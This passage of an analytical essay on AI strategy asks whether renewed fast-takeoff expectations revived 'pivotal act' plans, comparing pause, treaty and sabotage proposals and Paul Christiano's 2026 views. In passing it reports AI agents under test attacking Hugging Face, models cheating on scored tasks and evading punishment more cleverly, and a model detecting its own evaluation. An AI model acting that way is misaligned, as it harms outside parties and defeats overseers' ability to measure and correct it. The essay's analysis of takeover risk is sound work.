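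Labs have little incentive to slow down alone. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that each week a lab holds back, its rivals can win its customers, investors and researchers. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Most of those calling for a slower pace concluded that Congress or a treaty should impose it, though a believer in pivotal acts might take the same competitive pressure as proof that somebody has to stop the other labs by force.

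Those who expected the fastest takeoff asked for the same thing, but sooner. After METR's report, the AI Futures Project called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors wanted governments to be able to limit how fast capabilities advance, shut down dangerous experiments, and keep automated research on isolated networks. They recommended that countries develop verification tools before they need an agreement, which partly addresses the worry that treaties take longer than a fast takeoff allows.

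The table classifies these proposals by who would act, how much force they involve and whose agreement they need.

| Proposal | Who acts | Force | Whose consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner's national project | One state and its allies | Held in reserve if rivals refuse a deal | The leading state's own government |
| Mutual sabotage (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang) | Rival states | Covert sabotage, then attacks on data centres | Not the target's |
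| Barten's demonstration | One lab, through its AI | None intended | Nobody's beforehand; the public decides afterwards |
| RAND's strategy, as Clark describes it | One state | Left open | That state's own government |
| Treaty by Scher and colleagues | A coalition led by the US and China | Sanctions, and disruption of forbidden projects | Member states |
| *AI 2040* by the AI Futures Project | States, by agreement | Threat to destroy computing hardware | Member states |
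| Amodei's pacing plan | Labs, then governments | None at first, legal penalties later | The labs taking part, then legislatures |

Barten's proposal is the only one that leaves the decisive step to a lab, and the only one that avoids force. In the others, states hold any serious force. Unilateral action returned in Aschenbrenner's national project and in sabotage between rivals, but with governments acting instead of labs.

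Like other forms of government backing, moving the act from a lab to a government gives it more authority at home but not in the countries it targets. The reasons for the move may be partly practical, because armies and intelligence agencies are better at destroying data centres than a lab is. Aschenbrenner's reasons were mostly practical too, as he thought startups could not protect their secrets from China or manage an intelligence explosion safely.

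Different takeoff beliefs sometimes led to the same proposal. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 conversation hosted by Patel (2026), Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The researcher Ege Erdil put the chance at about 20%. They agreed that the United States should stop antagonising China if the world is going to need a treaty. This is only weak evidence that takeoff beliefs don't matter, because a 20% chance within about two years is high enough to make most people want a plan.

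### The prediction about Christiano

Most people in the table had always expected a fast takeoff or had never said what they would do in one. People who rejected pivotal acts and then changed their minds about takeoff are a better test. Christiano is the best-documented case, and in 2022 someone predicted how his views would change.

A commenter on Christiano's response to *AGI Ruin* described their own view as roughly what Christiano would think if he expected AI much sooner. At the time, Christiano gave about a 15% chance of a "singularity" by 2030 and 40% by 2040. The commenter thought that if Christiano raised the 2030 figure to 50%, he would still hold most of his listed disagreements with Yudkowsky, but he would expect a faster takeoff, less competent governments and more risk that one project would get ahead alone, and he would have less faith in coordination and policy.

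In November 2026 Paul Christiano came close to meeting the condition. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. In a series of three lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years.

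| What the commenter predicted | What Christiano said in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Faster takeoff | A rapid intelligence explosion could come within a year |
| Less competent governments and society | Risk assessment and governance are probably too immature to notice in time that things are going wrong |
| More chance of one project leading alone | China could steal a lab's superintelligence in the middle of the explosion |
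| Fewer useful warnings | An AI break-in that summer followed almost the same course as a takeover attempt would |
| Less effective coordination | Labs should slow down now, and shared safety standards and international coordination should follow |
| Higher risk of catastrophe | About even odds of a takeover if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can |

In the break-in, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Christiano thought the main things the agents lacked were a view of humans as obstacles to overcome and an ambition to take over completely.

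The predictions about speed and risk came true, and the one about competence partly did. Christiano worries that a lab would be unable to protect its lead, and does not describe any lab pulling ahead for good. This worry is one reason he wants labs to pause work on better algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. Without that security, he thinks, a lab that saw its models going badly wrong would find it too risky to stop.

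Christiano's strategic advice has not moved toward pivotal acts, although the takeoff explanation suggests it would. He asks for a slowdown and shared rules, and does not propose that anyone use an aligned AI to stop everyone else. He may well still have less faith in coordination than he had in 2022, because people can recommend a plan they expect to fail if they think the alternatives are worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarked that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is very close to the one he might have described in 2016.

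Christiano is only one person, and his circumstances had also changed. He had been head of safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, and was speaking as a private citizen. Someone in that position would find it awkward to recommend that a lab disable its competitors, whatever his views. But he had opposed such plans before he held these roles, and a faster takeoff strengthens his objection to the power they would give a lab.

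### What else had changed since 2017

The return of fast-takeoff expectations is not a clean test, because other relevant things changed between 2017 and 2026, most of all governments. When MIRI published its eight steps, hardly any politicians had an opinion about superintelligence. *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* (Common Dreams) reports that in November 2026 a member of Congress called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, after Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that superintelligence was arriving. Rodriguez reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast.

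Wang had proposed deterrence by sabotage the year before. Now, according to Anews' *Meta AI chief says superintelligence is coming* (2026), he wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", and he wanted AI companies to act in meaningfully different ways.

Political attention to AI gives people who fear a fast takeoff alternatives to unilateral action. In 2017, a researcher who expected AGI to appear suddenly could see no government ready to respond, but in 2026 the same researcher could testify to Congress, sign a letter or help draft a treaty. So even if beliefs about takeoff speed had caused the whole decline in support for pivotal acts, the return of fast-takeoff expectations might not have revived unilateral plans.

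The second difference is that alignment looks harder to people who work with the most advanced models. Christiano thinks no single current approach gives people better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. In his lectures he described models that cheat to get high scores and sometimes respond to punishment by cheating more cleverly. Rodriguez reports that the testers of OpenAI's model Astra found that, about half the time, it could tell it was being tested, and that they told the company they could not say whether it was safe. Doubts like these led MIRI's leaders to give up the plan while they still expected a fast takeoff, and similar doubts could keep others from taking it up now.

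Public scrutiny instead affects what labs can say. Anthropic was preparing to go public when METR's report came out. A company in that position could not publish a plan to sabotage its competitors without inviting lawsuits and probably a government investigation.

Labs are secretive enough that one could still have a private plan for a pivotal act. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). These reasons have nothing to do with pivotal acts, but a lab planning one would also need to be secretive. As Kokotajlo's correction to his own argument showed, a project can hold its lead through a fast takeoff only if it keeps most of its progress to itself. Evaluators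 working inside the labs would make a secret plan harder to keep, although their job is to look for dangerous models, not to investigate executives.

Discussion of what to do with an aligned superintelligence has at least become more open. In December 2026 Don't Worry About the Vase reported that there had been a lot of recent talk about the subject and that many people had said they opposed a "handover", meaning that humans give the future over to AI. Mowshowitz thought that once somebody had built a superintelligence, every known alternative to a handover looked even worse in some way, and he took this as a reason not to build one. The old answer, the pivotal-act plan, was to use the AI for one task and buy time.

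How much the absence of lab-led plans should count depends on how surprising it is. Suppose someone starts out thinking that takeoff beliefs and legitimacy objections are equally likely to have caused most of the decline in support. They put the chance of seeing no prominent lab-led plan in 2025 and 2026 at 30% if takeoff beliefs were the main cause, and at 90% if legitimacy objections were. Seeing none should then lower their probability for the takeoff explanation from 50% to 25%. But if engaged governments, doubts about alignment and fear of publicity would have raised the 30% chance to 80%, their probability should fall only to 47%.

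These numbers are invented, and the second set is probably closer to the truth than the first. Also, METR's report appeared on 5 November 2026, so people who changed their minds about takeoff because of it had only weeks to reconsider what anyone should do.
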